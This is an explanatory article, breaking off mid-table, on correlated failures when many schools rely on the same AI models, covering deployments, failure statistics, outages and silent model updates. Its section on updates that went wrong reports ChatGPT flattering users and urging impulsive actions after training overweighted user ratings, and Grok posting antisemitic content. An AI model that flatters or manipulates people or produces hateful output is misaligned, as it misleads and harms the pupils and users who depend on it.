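# Correlated failures when many schools rely on the same AI model

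## What does it mean for one AI model to serve many schools?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that companies use to build many separate products. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on foundation models, and so do many of the less familiar tutoring assistants, lesson planners and marking tools that schools buy. Few companies can afford to train such a model. A deployer is an organisation, such as a school, university or employer, that uses an AI system on people, and there are far more deployers than models. Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models built from the same parts. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety.

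The main worry about monoculture is correlated failure, in which deployers fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose a school's AI tutor explains negative numbers badly. If a nearby school uses an unrelated tutor, a teacher who compares notes with a colleague there has a fair chance of noticing the problem. If both schools use the same tutor, their notes will probably match, which will seem to confirm that the explanation is sound.

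Monoculture describes schools' reliance on the same model, but that reliance isn't necessarily a mistake. The shared model may be better than any a school would have picked for variety, and when its provider fixes a fault, the fix reaches every school, as the fault did. How strongly failures correlate in practice has to be measured.

### From the model to the learner

Three parties usually shape what a pupil gets from a foundation model. A provider, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the model. A vendor pays for access through an API (application programming interface), which lets its software send requests to the model. The vendor writes standing instructions for how the model should respond, may attach a syllabus, and sells the result under its own brand. A school, district or ministry then decides who may use the product and with which settings. The number of schools a fault affects depends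 mostly on which party introduces it.

| Where the fault enters | Invented example | Who may meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The model mixes up two steps of long division | Users of every product that runs on the model |
| Vendor's product | A filter blocks harmless questions about human reproduction | Every school that buys the product |
| School, district or ministry | An administrator loads last year's syllabus | Everyone under that administrator |
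| Learner | A pupil words a question ambiguously | That pupil |

Dayton, Ohio, illustrates the lower links. According to NPR's *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools* (2026), the city's school district paid the company SchoolAI $72,600 last school year for several AI tools. One was Jordan, a chatbot playing a listless teenager who asks students for advice. District administrators designed Jordan with SchoolAI and an outside consultant, and a small group of students at one alternative school talked to it. Any harm from the character's design would have been limited to that group. A bug in SchoolAI's software could have affected its other customers, and a fault in the underlying model could also have affected customers of SchoolAI's competitors.

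Faults at the top of the chain do happen. Newsday reported in December 2025 that Grok would go into Salvadoran schools, and noted that earlier that year xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had taken down posts by Grok that appeared to include antisemitic comments praising Adolf Hitler. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the cause was the model itself or the instructions for Grok's public account. A fault in the model would have exposed any tutoring product running on Grok at the time, but if the account's instructions were the cause, a tutor with different instructions might have escaped.

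The middle links can also stop a fault or change its effects. Jordan's school assistant, Siraj, draws its answers from the official curriculum and attaches a reference to each, which pupils and teachers can look up, according to the Government of Jordan's *OpenAI Includes Jordan in the “Education for Countries” Initiative*. In Estonia, researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI so that the schools' version of ChatGPT would answer students' queries with questions instead of solutions, Singer (2026) reported in *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns*. Adjustments like these may make a shared model behave differently from one country to the next. They can also introduce new faults nationwide, since a flaw in the Estonian adjustment would affect every Estonian school that uses the service, though no schools elsewhere.

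When a ministry chooses an AI tutor for thousands of schools through a national programme, the ministry is in effect the deployer, and headteachers who might have chosen a different one have no say.

### Why different names can hide one model

A vendor can give a rented model any name and character, so the number of products on the market is a poor guide to the number of models beneath them. For example, Jordan's education ministry launched its Siraj pilot in October 2025 with Replit (2025), an American company whose software builds other software. Zawya reported a later agreement with OpenAI to improve Siraj. A pupil in Amman who uses Siraj and a pupil in Tallinn who uses ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's service for schools and universities, therefore see differently named assistants with OpenAI behind both.

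It is plausible that the two pupils share a model as well as a provider, but only the shared provider is well documented. OpenAI (2026) listed GPT-5.2 alongside ChatGPT Edu when it launched its Education for Countries programme in January, and Estonia and Jordan were both in the first group of members. But membership doesn't establish that Siraj runs on GPT-5.2, and Siraj was already in use before the agreement.

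The models behind El Salvador's tutors are even harder to trace. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) named Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as suppliers. The article is limited evidence, and it doesn't establish whether Kira Learning's and I Hate Flying Bugs' software runs on Grok or something else, so the tutors could all use one model or three different ones.

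Conversely, one name can cover several models in succession. When OpenAI announced its Estonian agreement in February 2025, it promised that ChatGPT Edu would include its latest models. A school can therefore keep the same product while the model behind it changes. Gemini is the name of both Google's chatbot and a family of models, and Google's *The Gemini app is now available to all education users* (2025) described the chatbot as incorporating LearnLM, another family of fine-tuned models. Saying that a school uses Gemini therefore only loosely identifies the model its pupils use.

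### Announced use and actual use

The largest figures for schools using one AI model come from plans. In December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would deploy Grok across more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over the next two years, for over one million students. By September 2026, the reported number of schools was much smaller. Minero (2026), in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, reported President Bukele's statements that a pilot had run in 171 public schools for a little over a year, that the programme had since spread to more than 1,000, and that it would reach every public school within 18 months. That would be about March 2028, a few months later than xAI's date.

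We can't assume that even the 1,000 schools all use Grok. The pilot was running before xAI signed anything, and the wider reform began with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). That article put the target at about 500,000 students, half of xAI's number. Musk did write in August 2026 that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador", according to Martínez's *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (2026). So Grok is probably in some classrooms, but none of these figures is a count of the pupils who use it.

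Siraj's use in Jordan is hard to measure because sources may count users differently. Jordan News' *Siraj* reported 202,262 active users and 1,068,946 interactions by the end of 2025, or about five interactions per user. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that over 1 million students and over 100,000 teachers had "engaged" Siraj. The number of users may have grown fivefold in five months, or "engaged" may cover anyone who ever opened the assistant, while "active" covers fewer people.

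Estonia and Kazakhstan offer cleaner comparisons because ChatGPT Edu is OpenAI's own product and the company has published both plans and results. The Estonian plan was to give all secondary school students and teachers access, beginning with the 10th and 11th grades by September 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). By May 2026 the service reached over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. (OpenAI's January figure was higher, at more than 30,000, but it included universities and researchers.) In Kazakhstan, the announced deal covered 165,000 educators, according to Singer. OpenAI later counted 44,000 active educators, roughly a quarter as many, who sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. Because these users are teachers, a fault in ChatGPT Edu would reach Kazakh pupils mainly through lesson plans and worksheets, where a teacher has at least a chance to catch it.

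Google's potential reach is much larger. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026, Education Week) reports that Google Classroom, a platform for assignments and course materials, has more than 150 million users by Google's count, and that Google opened its Gemini tab to school students of all ages in August 2026. The tab had been limited to students 18 and over, though the separate Gemini app had been available to education users of all ages since June 2025. Students can use the tab to turn course materials into flashcards and practice quizzes, or to get help with an assignment.

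The 150 million are Classroom users, and the number with the Gemini tab must be lower. Google (2026) limited the change, which began on 10 August, to students whose administrators had already given them access to Gemini or to Gemini Notebook, a companion study tool. The tab was on by default but stayed off where an administrator had switched it off for students. Google's *Utah State brings Gemini for Education to all K-12 schools* promised access to over 708,000 students and educators from the 2026–27 school year, and Singer reported that Miami-Dade County had rolled out Gemini for more than 100,000 high school students. Both figures describe access rather than use, and the two are hard to separate even at a single school. The principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio told Education Week that Gemini was turned off there because teachers hadn't had the training, but the same article includes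 a photograph of a Plymouth class using the Gemini app for the first time.

The default has since changed again. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced updated school controls on Google's blog on 3 November, and *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) described the update as a tightening of default AI access for school students. The same package brought Guided Learning, a tutoring feature that prompts pupils with step-by-step questions, to Google Classroom worldwide. Here Google is both provider and vendor, and it also chooses the setting that applies until a school changes it, so three points at which schools might have differed are almost reduced to one.

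Younger pupils have fewer chatbots to choose from than older ones, which seems to be a side effect of age limits more than anyone's plan. Jiang called Gemini the only AI chatbot available to students of all ages from kindergarten through high school. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default and closed to under-13s, the version of ChatGPT for teenagers runs on personal accounts, and Anthropic bars minors from its chatbot Claude. Iceland has a different arrangement. Singer reported that several hundred teachers in its national pilot are trying either Gemini or Claude, and that students use neither for now.

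### Four kinds of shared failure

The simplest problem schools can share is an interruption or a change to the service. If a teacher plans a revision lesson around practice quizzes in the Gemini tab and the tab fails to load, every other school that planned the same kind of lesson that morning has the same problem. A change can also surprise schools when the service is working. Plymouth's principal, for example, learned from a news story that Google had opened Gemini to younger students.

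Schools that use the same model can also receive the same wrong answers. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* describes a case from research on how teachers use AI to personalise lessons. A chatbot suggested Minecraft, whose world is made of blocks, for a lesson on circles, radius and diameter. A geometry teacher would probably see the problem and move on. Fewer teachers notice subtler errors, and if the model tends to make the same suggestion whenever someone asks for a fun lesson on circles, many classes will get the same unsuitable lesson.

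Sharing a model also affects decisions about people. A girl might write sound but unusually structured essays and get low scores from her school's marking tool. If she moves to a school whose tool comes from a different vendor but uses the same model, she could get low scores again for the same reason. Two schools would then appear to have independently reached the same judgement of her writing, and a third school or an employer would have reason to believe them.

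Shared ideas and viewpoints are the hardest of the four to recognise as a failure, because each piece of work may be good. For example, thirty pupils might ask the same assistant why the Roman Empire fell, and most of them might hand in the same three causes in the same order. If they ask whether voting should be compulsory, they may all see the same side of the argument first. A teacher marking the essays one at a time would find little to correct, and would notice the lack of variety only when the class tried to hold a debate.

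## Why does it matter whether schools fail together or separately?

If 1,000 schools use AI tutors that each have a 2% chance of failing badly in a given term, we should expect an average of 20 failures per term. Sharing a model doesn't change that average, which depends only on each tutor's own chance of failing, but it does change how much the number varies from term to term. If the failures are independent, the number will nearly always fall between 10 and 30. If the tutors all work or all fail together, then on average 49 terms in 50 will have no failures, and in the other term the tutors will fail at all 1,000 schools.

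### The same average, a wider spread

Error correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), shows how far two systems err on the same cases. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. To see what it does to the total, score each school 1 if its tutor fails and 0 if it doesn't. With n schools, each failing with probability p, the expected total is np. Each score has a variance, or average squared distance from its mean, of p(1 − p). Any two schools also have a covariance of ρp(1 − p), which measures how far their scores move together. The variance of the total is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice:

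variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and describes a typical distance from the average. The results for 1,000 schools and a 2% failure rate are as follows.

| ρ | Average number failing | Standard deviation | Effective number of schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 14.7 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 77 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 | 1 |

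A correlation of 0.01 between schools' failures would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two schools. But across 1,000 schools, it more than triples the standard deviation of the number that fail, because it applies to nearly half a million pairs.

The effective number is the number of independent schools that would give the same protection as a given set of correlated ones. By the same formula, the share of schools that fail has a variance of p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, while for m independent schools it would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. At ρ = 0.3, 100 schools and 1,000 schools both spread the risk about as well as 3.3 independent ones, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ.

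*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula for calculating that number to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied it to forecasting agents running on one model, and found that ten agents counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters and forty as fewer than 1.5.

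The effective number measures the size of the spread but gives little information about its shape. If our 1,000 tutors either all work or all fail in 30% of terms, and fail independently in the rest, every school fails at the same time about once in 167 terms. In a second case, a shared fault appears once in 50 terms and causes about 557 schools to fail, while in other terms about 9 fail for separate reasons. Both cases average 20 failures a term and have a ρ of 0.3, but a ministry would prepare for them quite differently.

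Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied a panel of ten AI judges that pick the better of two answers. When they simulated mistakes concentrated in a group of judges with a common bias, the panel's majority decisions became less reliable, but its effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

### What a second source is worth

Correlation also affects how much a pupil gains from checking an answer. Suppose she asks three chatbots the same question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they run on the same model and always give identical answers, all three are wrong in 10% of cases, and asking the second and third makes her more confident without making the answer more likely to be right.

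Most real pairs of sources probably fall in between. When one source is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is each source's overall chance of being wrong and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If p is 10% and ρ is 0.3, that chance is 37%, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

Even when two sources are both wrong, though, they may give different answers, and their disagreement is then a useful warning. In Kohli's experiment, nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about how one sentence bears on another. Most of the questions were presumably easy to read but hard to settle. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. The published figures imply that the models all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51 and disagreed on the other 22. When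 the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

I would be careful about carrying those percentages into a classroom.

The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are matters of judgement, which are less common in school arithmetic.

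### When the spread does harm

Whether schools fail together matters when harm grows faster than the number of schools affected, perhaps because a regional team can send replacement materials to 30 schools but not to 300. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, for example, expected harm is the variance plus the square of the average, which comes to about 420 units for independent failures, 6,300 at ρ = 0.3 and 20,000 at ρ = 1. If harm is only proportional to the number of failures, as it is for a ministry that counts only spoiled lessons, the ministry should be indifferent between 20 failures every term and 1,000 failures every fiftieth term.

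When schools fail together, pupils also lose alternatives. A pupil whose AI tutor has failed can use a friend's at another school, but only if that one still works. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes the same problem for job applicants, who may be rejected everywhere if every employer uses an algorithm that ranks them low.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that sharing a ranking can make the average outcome worse. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. If both use the same ranking, the firm that hires second gets the runner-up. With its own independent ranking, that firm would instead hire the remaining candidate it rated highest, who may well be better than the runner-up. Both firms can therefore have good reason to choose a more accurate shared ranking, yet make worse hires overall than if each had used its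 own judgement. The variance formula doesn't capture this effect because it holds each school's chance of failing fixed. The result seems most relevant to schools that compete for the same applicants.

Agreement can also hide errors, and learners don't seem to catch most of them by checking. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 177 people a statistics chatbot with planted errors, along with an online textbook, access to search engines and a small bonus for reporting problems. Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who didn't.

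Some participants saw no need to check an answer that fitted what they already knew. That habit is riskier when sources share a model. If a teacher wrote last week's worksheet with the same model the tutor uses, the pupil may already have learned the error that the tutor repeats.

### The case for failing together

Some burdens grow more slowly than the number of schools affected, mainly the work of correcting faults. If twenty schools have unrelated faults, each fault has to be noticed and repaired separately, but a fault shared by 1,000 schools may need to be noticed and repaired only once. Schools also shared mistakes before AI arrived, through common textbooks, curricula and examinations.

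In May 2017, the English exam board OCR set a GCSE question on *Romeo and Juliet* about Tybalt's hatred of the Capulets. Tybalt is a Capulet, and OCR had meant the Montagues. According to Ofqual's *Notice of Intention to Impose a Monetary Penalty* (2018), the error had apparently been there since the first draft, and OCR learned of it when one school telephoned during the exam. Expert checkers had missed it because they read the question as it should have been, according to OCR's *Romeo and Juliet* (2017).

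One call was enough to start a remedy for all 4,299 students who had answered the faulty question. OCR amended the mark scheme, then estimated what each student who wrote about the play would have scored, using their marks elsewhere in the qualification. Each student received the estimate or the examiner's mark, whichever was higher. OCR based the estimates on how marks on the different parts usually go together, which it worked out from students who had written about *Macbeth* and two other plays. If everyone had answered the faulty question, that year's exam would have offered no such comparison.

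A textbook error in Texas had a similar history. In 2015, a ninth-grader near Houston noticed that a caption in his McGraw-Hill geography book described enslaved Africans as "workers", and sent his mother a photo. MPR News' *Why calling slaves 'workers' matters* (2015) reported that the caption had passed several layers of editors and the official reviewers, and that Texas alone had 100,000 copies of the book. After the mother's complaint spread online, the publisher promised to change the digital version immediately and the printed one at its next run, in about a decade, according to The Texas Tribune (2015). It later offered schools stickers or free replacement copies.

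A shared error can also last for years. In *Middle-School Texts Don't Make the Grade*, Hubisz (2003) reviewed the 12 most popular American physical science textbooks for middle schools and found none acceptable. An estimated 80% of the country's middle-school students used them, according to Galley (2001). One book labelled a photograph of the singer Linda Ronstadt as a silicon crystal, and its previous edition had labelled her a vacuum triode. Hubisz partly blamed publishers' efforts to satisfy selection committees in a few large states, whose criteria then shaped the books used everywhere else. Schools therefore had less variety than the 12 titles suggested.

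Correcting once can also be expensive. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas must spend up to $8.4 million on roughly 4,200 corrections to Bluebonnet Learning, a curriculum the state developed. Educators had complained of incorrect answer keys, among other problems. According to WTOP's *Hundreds of corrections being issued for Texas’ Bible-infused curriculum* (2026), the state education agency put the number of changes at about 1,900 and said most weren't responses to factual errors.

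### What an interactive model changes

Every copy of a textbook has the same words, so one reader's complaint applies to all of them. The Indian state of Odisha made use of this in July 2026, after an inquiry found 1,678 errors in its textbooks for Classes 1 to 4. The Pioneer's *Odisha invites public feedback on revised class 1–4 textbooks after error row* (2026) reported that the state put corrected versions online and gave the public seven days to comment before printing.

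A chatbot's answer depends on how the pupil words the question, on what came earlier in the conversation and often on chance, so one pupil may get a bad explanation of standard deviation while her neighbour gets a good one. A screenshot of the bad explanation proves that the model went wrong once, but the teacher can't tell from it how many other pupils saw the same mistake.

This variation makes errors harder to find. Suppose each pupil has a 15% chance of reporting an error, as Li and colleagues' learners did. If an error appears in a textbook that 30 pupils read, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.85³⁰, or about 99%. If a chatbot gives the error to only one of the 30, the chance is 15%. The 99% is too high, since an explanation that convinces one pupil will tend to convince the others, but the gap would probably still be large.

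Some chatbot errors are easy to spot. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, describes a model that mentioned birds and fishes in its feedback on a question about owning cats and dogs. The study also warns of convincing but wrong explanations that "silently" give students incorrect concepts.

Once someone has found a fault, a provider may be able to correct it for every school overnight, whereas a textbook correction can wait a decade for a new print run. Reaching the pupils who have already learned the mistake is harder. OCR had every affected student's script, but a provider would need to have kept the conversations and be allowed to search them. The correction also takes more work to check than one in a textbook. An editor can read the new caption, but a provider has to try the question in many wordings, and the change may alter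 answers that were right before.

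## What happens when the shared service stops or changes for everyone at once?

A shared AI service can disrupt lessons even if it gives no wrong answers. It may stop working, which everyone notices within minutes. The provider may also change how the model behaves, which can take much longer to notice because the AI tutor still replies.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users on the same Thursday morning, American time. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) noted that outages are common but that all three services going down at once is unusual. The UTC times below come from the companies' notices, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service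 Outages*.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT | About 14:43 | First fix at 15:17, incident closed at 16:15 | A routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages overlapped for 93 minutes. The overlap would be 34 minutes if ChatGPT's outage ended with the first fix, but OpenAI recorded more errors afterwards, so 34 is probably too low. Some users also reported problems with Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged an incident, and CircleID found none in the history of Google's cloud service.

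The number of people affected is unknown. In *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally*, Kapoor (2026) cites more than 43,000 ChatGPT reports on Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, but most people who can't open a chatbot probably don't file one.

The amount of teaching at risk depended on the time zone. ChatGPT's problems began at 10:43 in New York, in the middle of the school morning, but at 17:43 in Tallinn and Amman. Grok's outage ran from 7:30 to about 11:07 in El Salvador, though it isn't known whether any AI tutor there stopped working.

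According to Duke IT's *AI* (2026), a log from Duke University, the morning outage affected both ChatGPT Edu and a separately named service, DukeGPT. The technology office posted its first notice 28 minutes after OpenAI's trouble began, and 18 minutes later it added that Claude was having problems too. It closed the incident at 14:33 local time, more than two hours after OpenAI had closed its own. The log covers access to the services, so it doesn't show what happened in classes or tests.

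Learning platforms can also fail while the AI models are working. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, interrupted Canvas, where many universities keep assignments and course materials.

### Did the three outages have a common cause?

Claude and Grok, which began failing about seven minutes apart, have a known link. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre whose chips belong to SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them.

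A fault in Memphis is therefore a reasonable guess for these two services, but neither company has confirmed it. The guess is also harder to support if Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, because Grok would then presumably run on other machines, and the fault would have had to affect something both sets depend on, such as power or a network.

ChatGPT's trouble is harder to connect to Claude's and Grok's. It started more than an hour later, and ITPro reported speculation on X that people who couldn't use Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. A rush of new users might expose a routing fault, but this is unproven. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were running normally.

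The overlap could also be a coincidence. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists 14 ChatGPT incidents in the year up to and including 3 September. At that rate, the chance that one begins in any given three hours is roughly 1 in 200. That figure makes coincidence look less likely than it is, since people only looked closely at that morning because the outages overlapped. If Claude and Grok had 20 three-hour outages a year between them, a ChatGPT outage would begin during one of them about once a decade by chance alone.

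Finding the cause would help predict whether the same thing will happen again. It would have made little difference to a school that morning, because teachers couldn't use the chatbots whether one shared fault or three separate faults had taken them down.

### How much time an outage costs

The causes of OpenAI's worst days in July 2026 are better documented. On 23 July, routine maintenance at one of its infrastructure providers mistakenly removed network routes, and OpenAI (2026) reported errors in ChatGPT and the API over nearly seven hours. Two days later, a faulty configuration update broke an internal service that logins depend on. OpenAI restored the earlier configuration after about 51 minutes, but a bug in the deployment system let an automated process reapply the faulty one, causing another 34 minutes of errors (OpenAI, 2026).

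The API failed along with ChatGPT on both days, so other vendors' products that run on OpenAI's models could have failed too. Pavithran's *ChatGPT down in UAE* lists complaints on 25 July from the United States, Europe, India, Japan, Australia and the Emirates. That day was a Saturday during the summer holiday in many countries, so the outage probably disrupted few lessons.

An institution can also lose its tools while other users keep theirs. On 2 October 2025, an OpenAI permissions error affected all Enterprise and Edu workspaces, the accounts that organisations manage. Some users lost search and other features for more than two hours, and full recovery took six and a half hours, according to OpenAI's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025). The error also made ChatGPT Record, a recording feature, available in some workspaces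 where administrators had switched it off. For a school, that might be worse than losing features, because those administrators would have had no reason to check whether recording was still off.

ChatGPT's total downtime over a year is hard to establish. Outage.Report gives 22 hours and 29 minutes, but the incidents it lists for the same 12 months add up to about 10 hours. It recorded 30 minutes for 23 July, far less than OpenAI did, and more than three hours for 25 July, when OpenAI recorded two periods of errors totalling 85 minutes. The availability figures on OpenAI's status page are averages across all customers, models and types of error, so a school can't use them to work out how much time it lost.

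Either total is small for a single class. If pupils use an AI tutor for 190 hours a year and outages are spread evenly across day and night, they would lose about 13 minutes a year at the lower total and 29 at the higher. But every class using the tutor during an outage loses it at the same time, and some may be sitting a test.

### How an update reaches a classroom

In a central update, the provider adjusts a model, often by training it further on example answers and user feedback, then tests and releases it. Users of the provider's own chatbot usually receive the new version automatically. A vendor's tutor also receives it if the vendor's software requests the model by a general name that always leads to the current version. The tutor keeps its name, instructions and syllabus, but the new version may follow the instructions differently.

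A provider can change a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model release notes* describe an update to GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026 that altered its response style in both ChatGPT and the API. Willison (2025) noted that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch.

Schools get notice of some changes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* announce new models, and an administrator had to enable one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, before anyone in an Edu workspace could use it. Schools have less choice when a model is retired. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Edu customers could keep it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users set up with their own instructions. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, custom GPTs on retired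 models then moved automatically to newer ones. If a teacher had spent the autumn refining an essay coach on GPT-4o, the same instructions would have been running on a different model by the summer term.

### Two updates that went wrong

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) explained that the company had given too much weight in training to users' "thumbs up" ratings. The standard tests didn't check for flattery. Marketing AI Institute reported that people who tried the model before release raised concerns, but not strongly enough to stop it.

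OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April. It finished for free users overnight and expected to finish for paying users on the 29th, about four days after the release. It is unclear how many schools' accounts received the update. In a school that received it, a pupil might have been told that a weak paragraph was excellent.

Grok published antisemitic posts in July 2025 because a code change brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to abandon. xAI made the change at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, in code that supplied instructions to Grok's public account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that the change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's chatbot to fix it.

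xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quoted. That would have spared tutors with their own instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thought that Grok's training had probably contributed as well. Both explanations could be partly right, since training affects what a model does with a bad instruction. A school using Grok might therefore have been less safe than xAI's statement implied.

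Both companies acted within days, but both faults had drawn loud public complaints. An update that made a model slightly worse at explaining fractions would probably stay in place longer, because few people outside schools would notice.

### Protection, and what it costs

A vendor can avoid silent changes by pinning, which means requesting a fixed, dated version of a model. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering was applied in ChatGPT, so a tutoring product pinned to the November 2024 version would presumably have been unaffected. But a pinned product also misses improvements and corrections, and it still fails when the provider's servers do.

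Pinned versions eventually expire, and the vendor then has to test a replacement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires most generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster. Six months is shorter than a school year, so a version that a vendor chooses in September may disappear before the summer. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave only three months' notice that the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027, in the middle of many schools' year.

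Schools that use ChatGPT Edu directly have less control over model changes than a vendor has. Their workspaces run on current models, and administrators can keep older ones only for a transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

In a staged release, the provider sends an update to a small share of users first and watches for problems before going further. After the outage of 25 July, OpenAI planned to monitor configuration changes for longer before they reach everyone. Staging reduces the number of schools that fail together, but the first users are still exposed to any faults. Two pupils in the same class may also briefly have different versions of the model, which is a problem if it is marking their essays. Staging works well for faults that show up at once, such as a broken login, but it catches flattery only if someone is checking for it.

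Where an administrator has to enable a new model, a school can run its own small trial. A few teachers could give the old and new models the same set of real questions from pupils and compare the answers. Each trial mainly takes staff time, which adds up when new models arrive often. OpenAI's release notes announced two new models for Edu workspaces within four weeks in the autumn of 2026.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, requires almost nothing from a school, but the provider usually decides when to do it. Rollback also removes any improvements the update made.

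A school needs a backup for outages. Ticong suggests testing the backup by temporarily removing the main AI model and checking that staff can finish the same task without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts. A second AI provider means another contract and more training, and it may fail at the same time as the first. On 3 September, a school with both ChatGPT and Claude could have lost both at once for up to 93 minutes.

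An offline fallback is cheaper and doesn't depend on any provider. It could be a textbook chapter, a printed worksheet or a quiz the teacher downloaded the day before. Since a class can expect to lose only minutes a year, anything more elaborate is hard to justify for ordinary lessons, and essay marking can usually wait until the service returns. A school that runs an examination through an AI service needs to be able to continue immediately, so it should have paper copies in the room and a rule for pupils who have already answered some of the questions on screen.

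## Do AI models from different companies make the same mistakes?

A second AI provider helps during an outage if its own servers keep running, but it can catch the first provider's mistakes only when the two models make different ones. Models from different companies share far more wrong answers than they would if they guessed at random. Researchers disagree about whether random guessing is the right comparison, and therefore about how much of the overlap comes from the way companies build their models.

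### The same wrong answers

The largest studies use leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a common test. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models on HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, and 349 on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. HELM uses 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the Hugging Face leaderboard uses 12,032.

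For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. A HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match 33% of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so random choices would match about 13% of the time, and the average pair matched 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

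Those percentages leave out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong. When Kim and colleagues included them, the overlap looked smaller. Two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. On the other 76%, a pupil who asked both models would see different answers and know that at least one was wrong, but she would still have to work out which to believe, if either.

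Some pairs of models were much more alike in their mistakes than others. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how strongly each feature of a pair was associated with agreement, holding the other features fixed. The table shows how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and how many percentage points each feature added to that rate.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
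|---|---|---|
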